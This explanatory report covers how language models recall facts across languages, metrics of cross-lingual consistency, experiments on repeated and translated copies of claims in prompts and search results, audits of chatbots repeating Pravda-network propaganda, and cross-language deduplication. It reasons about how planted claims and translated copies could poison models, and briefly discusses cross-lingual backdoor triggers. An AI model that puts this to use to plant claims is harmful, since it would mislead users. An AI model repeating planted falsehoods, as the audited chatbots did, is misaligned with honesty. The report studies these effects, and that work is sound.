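A shared name also connects only the subject of a claim across languages. In Blum and colleagues' experiment, the answers were the same in both languages too. If a claim says someone was born in Berlin in 1906, the place and date are written the same way in many languages, but the words for "silver-plated bicycles" differ from one language to the next. Poor translation can remove even the shared name, as it did with Catherine Colonna's surname in the Pravda network's French article.

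## Whether a model answers alike, and equally surely, in different languages

A model can learn a fact from English text and still fail to give it when asked in Japanese. The cause may be what the model learned, or how it finds and expresses the fact when it answers. If the problem is in answering, a Japanese copy of a planted claim could make what the model already learned easier to retrieve.

### Finding a fact and converting it

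In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues propose that a model first retrieves a fact through internal steps it also uses for English questions, then converts the English answer into the language of the question. They examined Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using 2,862 facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in six languages.

A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally produces token probabilities only after the last one. The researchers calculated these probabilities after every layer to see which word was most probable. When the model answered correctly in Japanese, the English word for the answer gained probability first and, on average, was the top prediction by layer 21. The Japanese word overtook it only in the last few layers.

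The model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 78.3% of the errors, the right English answer never ranked first, so the first step had failed. In the other 21.7%, the right English answer ranked first at around layer 21, but the model did not translate it into the right word in the other language.

A lack of vocabulary explains only part of the second kind of failure, since the model translated 56.1% of the answers correctly when asked to do so directly. Lu and colleagues measured the average difference between the model's internal states when it translated a word and when it recalled a fact, then added this difference at layer 21 while the model answered questions. When the model had found the right English answer, its final answer was now correct 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%. Combined with a similar adjustment for the first step, this raised accuracy by 19 percentage points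 on average. The adjustments taught the model no new facts, so it must have already stored many of the facts it had failed to give.

A model can fail differently in languages that share an alphabet with English. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that often gave the right answer, but in English instead of the language of the question. A strict scoring program would count this as a failure to recall the fact.

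If recall runs through English, an English copy of a planted claim should influence answers in many languages, and a Finnish copy should matter mainly for Finnish. But researchers disagree about whether the shared steps resemble English or no particular language (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026, *Shared Doubt*). There is also evidence that models recall some facts better in other languages. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, gave models factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, in the original language and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 78.1% on the Korean questions in Korean and 67.6% in English. Gemini and GPT-4o mini did better in the original language on all three tests, while two open models did better in English on the Arabic test.

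Flaws in the machine translation could explain part of the loss. But if models retrieved every fact through English, they should not do so much worse on English questions. Models may store local facts in ways tied to the language of the training text, in which case a translated copy of a claim could have its own effect.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The simplest measure of cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same answer in two languages. A stricter version counts only correct answers. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) compares 17 languages in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If a model gets 60 facts right in English and 50 in Korean, and 40 of those are right in both, the index for correct answers is 40/70, or 57%.

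RankC, which Qi, Fernández and Bisazza introduced in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), compares whole rankings instead. The model ranks the same M possible answers in two languages, and the score measures how much the top of one list overlaps with the top of the other:

P@j = (number of answers in the top j of both lists) / j

w_j = e^(M−j) / Σ e^(M−k), summed over k from 1 to M

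RankC = Σ w_j × P@j, summed over j from 1 to M

The weights w_j make the top of the list count most. With four possible answers, they are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The final score for two languages is the average over all questions.

Suppose a model ranks four cities as possible capitals of France:

| Language of the question | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Marseille | Paris | Lyon | Nice |
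| Spanish | Marseille | Lyon | Paris | Nice |
| Korean | Paris | Marseille | Lyon | Nice |

English and Spanish share their first answer but not their second, so P@2 is 0.5, the other values are 1, and RankC is 0.88. English and Korean have different first answers, so P@1 is 0 and RankC is 0.36, although Korean is the only language with the right answer. If someone then planted the false claim in Korean and the Korean ranking came to match the English one, RankC would rise to 1, meaning perfect consistency, but the model would be wrong in both languages.

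RankC also doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, so the model can get a perfect score for two languages and still be much more confident in one than in the other.

The measure may still help predict where a claim will spread. According to a summary in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more consistent across languages. When they edited individual facts directly in a model's weights, the new facts carried over only to languages with high RankC scores with English. Editing weights differs from training on web pages, but the result suggests that an English claim would reach some languages and not others.

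### Facts from one Wikipedia

A model can answer alike in two languages because it has read the same fact in both. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, tried to exclude this by choosing Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each one into the other 11 languages.

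They used two scores:

overall success = (answers correct in both the source language and the language asked) / (all questions)

transfer score = (answers correct in both) / (questions correct in the source language)

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success rate of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%, so when the language changed, it failed about a third of the questions it had answered correctly in the original language. Transfer ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian. In a series of Qwen models, overall success kept rising with size, but the transfer score largely levelled off at around 14 billion weights.

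The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% overall from memory and 94.3% when it could read the article in its original language, so poor reading was not the main obstacle. Telling it only the name of that language raised the score from 34.5% to 41.4%.

A fact may appear in the training text in a given language even if Wikipedia has no article about it in that language. If a fan site or a translated copy supplied the fact, the transfer score would overstate how much knowledge transfers between languages.

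Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested newer models on the same questions. Their "transfer score", which Goldman and colleagues call overall success, was 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.9% for GPT-5. Stronger models have since replaced both. The prompts differed, so the improvement over Gemini 2.0 Pro is only approximate.

The alphabet remained an obstacle for the large reasoning models in the 2026 study by Bandarkar and colleagues, even though the models wrote out their reasoning almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. The researchers also trained two of the models on a few hundred examples of considering what a respelled name might have been in its original language. This helped only a little, raising the smaller model's accuracy on ECLeKTic from 18.1% to 18.9%.

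### Searching memory through several languages

Models improved more when they worked through a question in other languages before answering. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in six models, without web search. The table shows the gains over answering directly on ECLeKTic questions asked outside the source language.

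| Method | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reason in the language of the question | 6 |
| Work through the question in English | 9 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 15 |
| Repeat that method 13 times and combine the answers | about 21 |

Letting the model choose a language worked slightly better than telling it to use the fact's true source language (53.1% against 51.0%). Even the best method left much of the model's knowledge unused. In one version with 13 attempts, counting a question as correct if any attempt was right raised the score by more than 44 points, though part of that gain came from lucky guesses. The model had no reliable way to pick out the right answer from its attempts.

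On a second set of questions, about facts found in every language's Wikipedia, searching through several languages also made answers more consistent. Some increase was inevitable, because accuracy rose and two correct answers always agree. Diskind and colleagues estimated how much agreement the gain in accuracy alone would produce by sorting pairs of answers into both right, one right and both wrong, and assuming that the rate of agreement within each group stayed the same. Actual agreement was 6 points higher than predicted. Since two right answers should agree anyway, much of the extra agreement probably came from matching wrong answers.

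With these methods, translated copies could add up even if the model transfers nothing between languages during training. Suppose a model has learned the claim about Cultramive separately in ten languages. If it retrieves answers in 13 languages and takes a vote, the claim could win with ten votes, whereas a claim learned in one language would probably lose. Nobody has tested this with planted claims. Copies in other languages would help less if the model instead picked a single language based on where a fact comes from.

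### A different answer or less certainty

When a model answers a question correctly in Hindi and wrongly in Hebrew, it may favour a different answer in Hebrew, or it may favour the same answer less strongly. Piratla and colleagues tried to tell these apart by asking each question ten times in each language. Combining the repeated answers should bring the Hebrew result closer to the Hindi one if the Hebrew answers only vary more, but not if the model favours a different answer in Hebrew.

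Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently answered in Hindi that the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was established in 1992, which is correct. Its answers in other languages were scattered but centred on about the same year. Across all the ECLeKTic questions, combining ten answers removed the difference between languages in about 90% of cases. On a multiple-choice test, the figure was about 95%. However, the researchers judged the similarity of ECLeKTic answers with a program that turns them into lists of numbers and may treat two nearby but different answers as the same.

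Piratla and colleagues describe lost certainty as a flattening of the probabilities. In their model, both languages rank the answers identically, but every difference in log probability shrinks by the same factor, γ:

model preference in the second language = γ × model preference in the source language

If γ is 0.5 and the model's preference for a claim over its rival is 3.0 in English, making the claim 20 times as likely, the preference in Hebrew is 1.5 and the claim is 4.5 times as likely. Greater confidence in the source language therefore carries over only in part. With five possible answers and the same γ, a probability of 0.9 in the source language guarantees at least 0.60 in the other language, and 0.99 guarantees at least 0.83.

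As predicted, the models' answers agreed more between languages on questions that they answered more confidently in the source language. But this compares different facts, and a well-known fact may appear more often in both languages, which would raise confidence in both without any transfer. Testing whether repeating a claim in Hindi makes a model surer of it in Hebrew would require changing the Hindi training text. Churina and colleagues did change the training text in an experiment that repeated claims in English and asked questions in Russian, and the false answers did not carry over as neatly.

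Piratla and colleagues leave open whether duplication in the training data determines how confident a model is, but they found that the number of languages in which a name appears on the web poorly predicted how many languages a model could answer in. Models answered a question about the Indian site of Pavagadh correctly in almost every language, although the name appeared on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. This is weak evidence against a large benefit from translated copies, because the researchers counted languages that mention the name rather than pages that state the fact.

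### Calibration by language

Models are usually less accurate outside English, so a well-calibrated model should also be less confident there. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models on multiple-choice questions, covering more than 100 languages in all. The table gives their results for two of the families on a test in 15 languages.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, other languages | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages |
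|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 61.2% | 41.5% | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Aya | 57.4% | 45.5% | 20.7% | 26.8% |

Llama 3 was generally underconfident outside English, so its confidence had fallen further than its accuracy. Aya, which its developers built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Neither pattern holds for every model. Qwen3's error was almost the same in English (12.1%) as in other languages (13.7%), perhaps because its training text covered more languages.

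A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model knows the answers. In Yoruba, Llama 3's error was only 8.2%, but it was guessing with suitably low confidence, and its accuracy on four-option questions was 27.4%.

Confidence scores taken from a late-middle layer were usually better calibrated than those from the last layer, except in English, where the last layer was best. This fits the idea that models find answers in middle steps shared across languages and lose something when they convert those answers into a particular language, although English-focused training could also distort the last layer.

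Instruction-tuning can make a model more confident in languages the tuning data does not cover. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned models on instructions in widely used languages and tested them in 42 languages. The models became more confident in Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, but no more accurate. Across all the languages, one version of the tuning raised Gemma 2 2B's average accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2% and its average calibration error from 0.051 to 0.317. Training the model to give the wrong options a little probability too reduced the error to 0.044, with almost no loss of accuracy.

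Confidence can therefore spread between languages without the knowledge to justify it. But this change affects true and false answers alike, so it might make a chatbot sound surer of a planted claim in Yoruba without strengthening that claim relative to competing answers.

The size of these errors depends heavily on the test. Huang and colleagues measured an average error of 0.023 for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, about a tenth of what Zhou and colleagues found for Llama 3 outside English. The models were trained differently and the tests used different prompts, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons across experiments.

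Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models in seven languages and found that the models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. Calibration still differed between languages after they controlled for accuracy.

### Signs of doubt and stated confidence

A model's internal state carries information about whether its answer is right, and some of that information has a similar form in different languages. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which answers were correct from the internal states of two models answering questions in French. They then used it in five other languages without further training.

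The score was the chance that the program would rate a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, the score was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.73 in Polish, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. The program generally got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the languages became less similar, but calibration depended mostly on how much the model's accuracy differed between the old language and the new one.

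The program may be detecting familiarity rather than truth, and Kyriakou and colleagues did not test whether a thoroughly learned false claim would look like a correct answer.

The model's stated confidence was much less responsive. Its accuracy on the same questions was 18% in Spanish, 13% in Russian and 12% in Japanese, while the calibration errors of its stated confidence were 0.59, 0.61 and 0.72. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its stated confidence averaged about 77%, 74% and 84%, and was therefore highest in Japanese, where it was least accurate.

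Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) that models also use overconfident wording in languages other than English. Even if a chatbot translated its hedges perfectly, users who speak different languages could get different impressions of how sure it was. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers how sure various phrases sounded, Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to expressions of high certainty than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to the least certain ones.

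### Why triggered behaviours are a different case

In 2024, He and colleagues reported that backdoors, which make a model behave a certain way when its input contains a trigger, spread across 26 languages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe the earlier results for larger models as near-perfect transfer, but found no transfer in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights.

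Model size is one possible reason for the difference, since larger models may connect languages better. But the newer tests also used different models, and the success of the attacks they covered varied greatly between models and did not rise steadily with size. Testing small and large versions of one model, trained the same way, would help separate these explanations.

Both results measure whether a trigger produces a particular response, not whether the model believes a claim. A model can produce that response every time without preferring one answer to another on any factual question. The trigger may also be the same string of characters in every language, so the model wouldn't have to connect a word with its translation, as it often must to recall a fact. A backdoor could therefore transfer well between languages even if facts hardly transfer at all, and a backdoor's failure to transfer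 doesn't rule out that facts do.

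## Copies that reach the model through search results

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a planted claim that never reached its training data. Translated copies may make such a claim easier to find, because a Latvian question is more likely to bring up a Latvian page than a Finnish one. The same claim may also appear several times in one set of search results. These results don't change the model's weights, but five pages that repeat one text can look like five sources that agree.

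Translated copies of a claim can appear to support each other only if a search returns pages in more than one language, which sometimes happens. If results came only in the language of the question, a user asking in Latvian what Cultramive sells would get the Latvian page and none of the other thirty-nine. Translation would then give the publisher more reach but no apparent agreement between pages. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. According to ISD's *Talking Points*, questions in Spanish and Italian brought up Russian state-attributed sources that were mostly in English. A claim can therefore reach Spanish speakers without a Spanish copy.

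### Repetition when sources disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran a controlled test of repetition inside a prompt. They made pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. A model read both tables and chose between the two details, labelled A and B. It could not rely on its training because the facts were made up.

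The researchers then named a source for each table and measured how much the answer changed:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | same tables without sources)

They scaled the probabilities of A and B to add up to 1, and averaged the results over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 45% when A comes from a social media user and B from a government agency. The source preference is the difference, −5 percentage points. If table A then appears twice and its probability rises to 75%, the source preference becomes +25 points, a rise of 30 points. On the log scale of model preference, the same change goes from −0.2 to 1.1.

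Without repetition, 11 of the 13 open models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media claim extra support in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |
| One table that named both users as sources | 6.17 |

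When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. The models' apparent tendency to side with the majority therefore seems to come mostly from reading the same text twice. A second user added about 6 points when the text appeared once and about 4 points when it appeared twice.

Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect more by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without repetition and instructing it to consider credibility. When governments were compared with social media users, the gap fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

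These copies were identical, whereas a translated copy shares few words with the original. But repetition does not have to be word for word to have an effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested reworded copies, using web passages on disputed yes-or-no questions such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models first answered without any passages, then read up to ten that opposed their answer. The models changed their answers in 70% to 77% of cases when the passages were rewordings of a single text, and in 63% to 68% when the passages came from different web pages.

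The experiment is less convincing as evidence that repetition persuades models better than independent sources do. The dataset has fewer than five passages on each side of a typical question, so the different passages may have run out while the rewordings continued up to ten. When Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer, it also did so after fewer different passages (1.27 on average) than rewordings (1.67).

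Repetition also had less effect when the prompt already contained one passage for each side. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rewordings then lost more of their effect than the different passages did, but this was not consistently true of the smaller models. One good rebuttal among the search results might therefore limit the effect of copies.

Real searches often return such a mixture. For their 2025 paper *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues searched Google for 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and kept the top ten pages for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages for 611 of the claims. Ge and colleagues point out that letting each passage vote on the answer fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones, and someone who publishes many copies of a claim could create that imbalance. Giving the model information about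 each source's reliability improved its accuracy. But a claim that no fact-checker has examined may have no opposing page.

### Repetition when nothing contradicts the claim

Extra copies of a claim like the one about Cultramive may do little to change the answer. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,900 questions about invented events, giving them up to five documents from which a stronger model could work out the answer. The table shows how often three of these models answered correctly.

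| Documents in the prompt | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| One | 53.2% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five exact copies of it | 52.5% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five rewordings of it | 56.7% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five documents of different kinds | 77.2% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Copies and rewordings made almost no difference, but a mixture of news stories, blog posts, social media posts, company texts and encyclopedia entries helped every model. The benefit remained on 252 questions where none of the documents contained the answer's wording. Ross and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of genres. The mixture may also help because a model that misreads one document may understand another that presents the fact differently.

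Here, as in training, a faithful translation is probably closer to a rewording than to a new document.

Ross and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not how confident the models were. Their question also assumed that the documents were true. A model can say what Cultramive sells by finding the answer on the page, but to judge whether the claim is true, it has to assess whether the page is good enough evidence.

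Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested the latter kind of question in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, using 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows how often four models answered "True" rather than "False". Except where noted, each report came from a different invented news outlet.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
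| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three reports in different words, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

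Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true and false claims about invented people at about the same rate, so they had only the reports to rely on.

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation, despite a note that all of them came from one source. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a single report so often that copies could hardly raise the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept the claim significantly more often after three identical reports than after one, but it accepted the claim every time after three reworded reports.

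More copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten identical reports, it fell to 44% in Llama 3.2 and 50% in phi4, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Prior knowledge also limited the effect. Phi4 accepted 7% of falsehoods about well-known facts with no report and 24% with three copies.

Metales and colleagues also ran a version in which the models could answer "Unsure", which comes closer to measuring confidence. In two models, repeated reports turned "Unsure" answers into definite ones. After one report, phi4 called 33% of the false claims true and was unsure about the rest. After three identical reports, it called 96% true. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 11% true after one report, 59% after three identical reports, and 100% after three differently worded reports.

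All the reports were in English. Translations never match word for word, so a model may treat them like the reworded reports, which persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. But it may also recognise that they tell the same story in the same order.

### The illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen and colleagues looked for it in language models by having them act as social media users. They showed each model five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. The model then rated the truth of that post's claim and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers also collected ratings of importance, interest and sentiment, because familiarity might raise every rating, not just truth. The table gives the average difference between repeated and new claims for two of the four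 ratings.

| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Qwen still rated the repeated claims as more true, so this distinction matters less for planted claims than for psychology.

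The experiment compares five appearances with none, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of seeing the claim once. Differences in the surrounding posts explained about 25% of the variation in the ratings, while the model, the type of rating and repetition together explained 6.4%.

The effect of repetition seems to depend on the task as much as on the model. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed its truth ratings here, but it was one of the 13 models that switched to the repeated claim when Schuster and colleagues had them choose between two answers. Repetition may influence a choice between rival claims even when it barely affects the rating of a single claim.

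### Passages in different languages

Several experiments put passages in different languages into one prompt, but they test the languages against each other. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models evidence in ten languages, including pairs of contradictory passages in different languages. On questions that required reasoning, evidence in languages with more training data was more persuasive. On simple factual questions, evidence in related languages was more persuasive. Evidence in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali corrected factual errors less often than reasoning errors, but this gap was small or absent for Icelandic and Swahili.

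The alphabet may explain part of this pattern, since Icelandic and Swahili use Latin letters and the other three languages do not. A model that reads a name in Bengali has to respell it in Latin letters before it can answer in English. Differences in alphabet also limit how well facts learned in one language during training carry over to another.

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts how often a model favors a claim in one language over a conflicting claim in another, whichever comes first in the prompt. Gemma 3 4B favored English over Russian 71 times and Russian over English 4 times. It favored Chinese over Russian 76 times and Russian over Chinese 9 times. Another model was almost evenly split between English and Russian, at 35 to 33. A Russian copy returned by the search may therefore have little influence on some models when it contradicts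 an English page.

*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) also tests how models handle disagreement between Chinese and English documents, using 300 constructed examples. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) is closer to the problem of translated copies. It machine-translates the documents relevant to a question and measures how accurately models cite the same document in different languages.

None of these four experiments tests whether a claim becomes more convincing when it appears in several languages. A direct test could give a model one English report, three English rewordings, or one report each in English, German and Finnish, and compare how strongly it prefers the claim in each case. Translation would be an easy way to create apparent agreement if the mixed-language reports worked as well as the rewordings. If they worked no better than a single report, translation would mainly help the claim appear in more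 searches.

### Audits of real chatbots

Experiments with invented facts do not show how often real chatbots repeat propaganda. Four audits that tested chatbots on Russian narratives have produced figures from 4% to 71%, partly because they measured different things.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it.

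Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit in April 2025. They put 13 English questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Five of the questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", came from NewsGuard. Three were about widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. The researchers read all 416 answers and recorded whether each confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

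For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. The audit covers 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about false or contested claims. An answer could count as repeating a claim even if it named the source and added a warning.

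*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), published by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, examined what four AI search assistants told users about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. It recorded whether their answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states.

| Audit | Answers examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Answers about false Pravda claims | Repeating the claim | 33% |
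| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416, in English, about known false claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Same | Same | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256, about claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263, about the Latvian election | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

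### Why the figures differ

GDI's figures differ from those of Alyukov and colleagues in large part because the two define "repeating" differently. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude did so in 28%. Those answers make up about 34% of all Mistral's answers about such claims and 20% of Claude's. This measure is closer to the one Alyukov and colleagues used when they found 5%.

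The choice of questions probably explains much of the rest. GDI asked only about topics that reliable news outlets had hardly covered, so a search had little else to return. Alyukov and colleagues included well-known falsehoods that many news organisations have debunked, such as the claim that American laboratories in Ukraine are developing biological weapons. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the NewsGuard questions and those based on obscure Pravda stories, and none came from the three general questions. The audits also tested different chatbots more than a year apart, so they do not show that the problem has grown.

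The same model can give very different answers to the same question. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Some answers said there was no evidence of this, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a warning, and some stated it as fact. Auditors who ask each question only once could get any of these answers.

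A chatbot can also cite a source without endorsing what it says. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites used them to support a false claim. Copilot gave 28 of those 34 answers but rarely confirmed the claims. Gemini cited no Pravda sites, so a ranking by citations would have made it look like one of the safest chatbots in the test, but it gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim.

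For *Experiment* (2025), the Baltic investigative outlet Re:Baltica put four questions to five chatbots and looked for Russian-funded or pro-Kremlin sources in their answers. Four chatbots cited at least one, and Gemini ranked as the "cleanest".

A citation can do harm even when the answer does not endorse the false claim. About a third of the Pravda citations that did not support a false claim appeared in answers that presented the question as a matter of conflicting reports. An answer may also use a source without citing it. GDI found that one of Claude's two ways of searching the web produced no citations, so GDI's researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

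### Data voids and deliberate influence

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than "LLM grooming", the deliberate effort to influence chatbots. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have turned up in answers to many kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. They also note that the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the topic.

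Their evidence supports the idea that planted claims succeed in data voids, where few other pages exist, but it is less useful for judging the publisher's intent. A publisher trying to influence chatbots would also succeed most often in these gaps, and publishing on every topic could be an easy way to fill them without finding them first. Data voids and deliberate influence are compatible explanations, and 13 questions are too few to rule either out.

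Data voids explain the Latvian findings less well. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. But their audit counted citations of any kind, and most of the answers were factually sound. A search assistant may cite Russian state media for an ordinary report on a well-covered event, but repeat a false Pravda story only when it finds nothing better. Only 1% of the hostile-state citations were to the Pravda network. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such.

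The language of the question made a large difference in Latvia but not in ISD's audit, where almost a fifth of chatbot answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. The figure was 12 out of 60 in Spanish and Italian and 9 out of 60 in German and French, a gap small enough to be chance. However, ISD did not ask questions in Russian. If assistants favour pages in the language of the question, Russian questions should bring up more Russian state media than questions in any of ISD's five languages. That fits a comparison with the 2026 Swedish election, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources.

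### Why the audits cannot measure the effect of translated copies

The Latvian result shows that the language of a question affects which sources an answer draws on. It is not evidence that publishing in more languages works, because Russian state media usually write in Russian, and an assistant that cites them in a Russian answer may be citing an original rather than a translation. The result also leaves open how an English answer would change if someone added Latvian and Finnish copies of the same claim.

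Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how assistants retrieve sources. Their reason is that citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the election. This is evidence against a late surge of interference, but not against a steady operation like the Pravda network, which publishes thousands of articles a day year-round. The network's 1% share of citations is stronger evidence that its copies were not the main cause of the results.

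None of the audits separates what a model learned in training from what it found in a search. A chatbot could repeat a false claim because its training data contained many copies, because its search returned one page that made the claim, or because the question suggested the answer.

GDI came closest to separating these explanations by blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The claims may have reached Claude through sites not on the list, or Claude may have relied on its training or the wording of the question. With only 34 answers in each condition, the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

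Researchers could measure the effect of copies in search results by keeping the model fixed and changing only the number and languages of the pages it receives. Isolating the effect of copies in training would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the translated copies and one without, on the same questions with web search turned off.

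## Removing duplicates across languages

Developers routinely remove duplicate pages from training data, because repeated text wastes computing time and makes models more likely to memorise it. Standard software finds duplicates by comparing wording. Translation changes nearly all of the wording, so the software wouldn't recognise the forty pages about Cultramive as copies of one page. If it did, it would remove thirty-nine of them before training.

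### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

The usual method for removing duplicates is MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them in full. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used it to build FineWeb2, a dataset of 5 billion web documents in over 1,000 languages.

The program first lists every sequence of five consecutive words in a document. "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles" has four such sequences, and the first two are "Cultramive is a company that" and "is a company that sells". The similarity of two documents, s, is the Jaccard index of their lists, which is the share of their distinct sequences that appear in both.

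A hash function then turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Across two documents, the smallest number is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences. The two documents' minimums are equal if that sequence is in both, which happens with probability s.

Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions, so each document became a list of 112 numbers, which they divided into b = 14 bands of r = 8. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. One band agrees with probability s⁸, so

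P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity s | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.02% |

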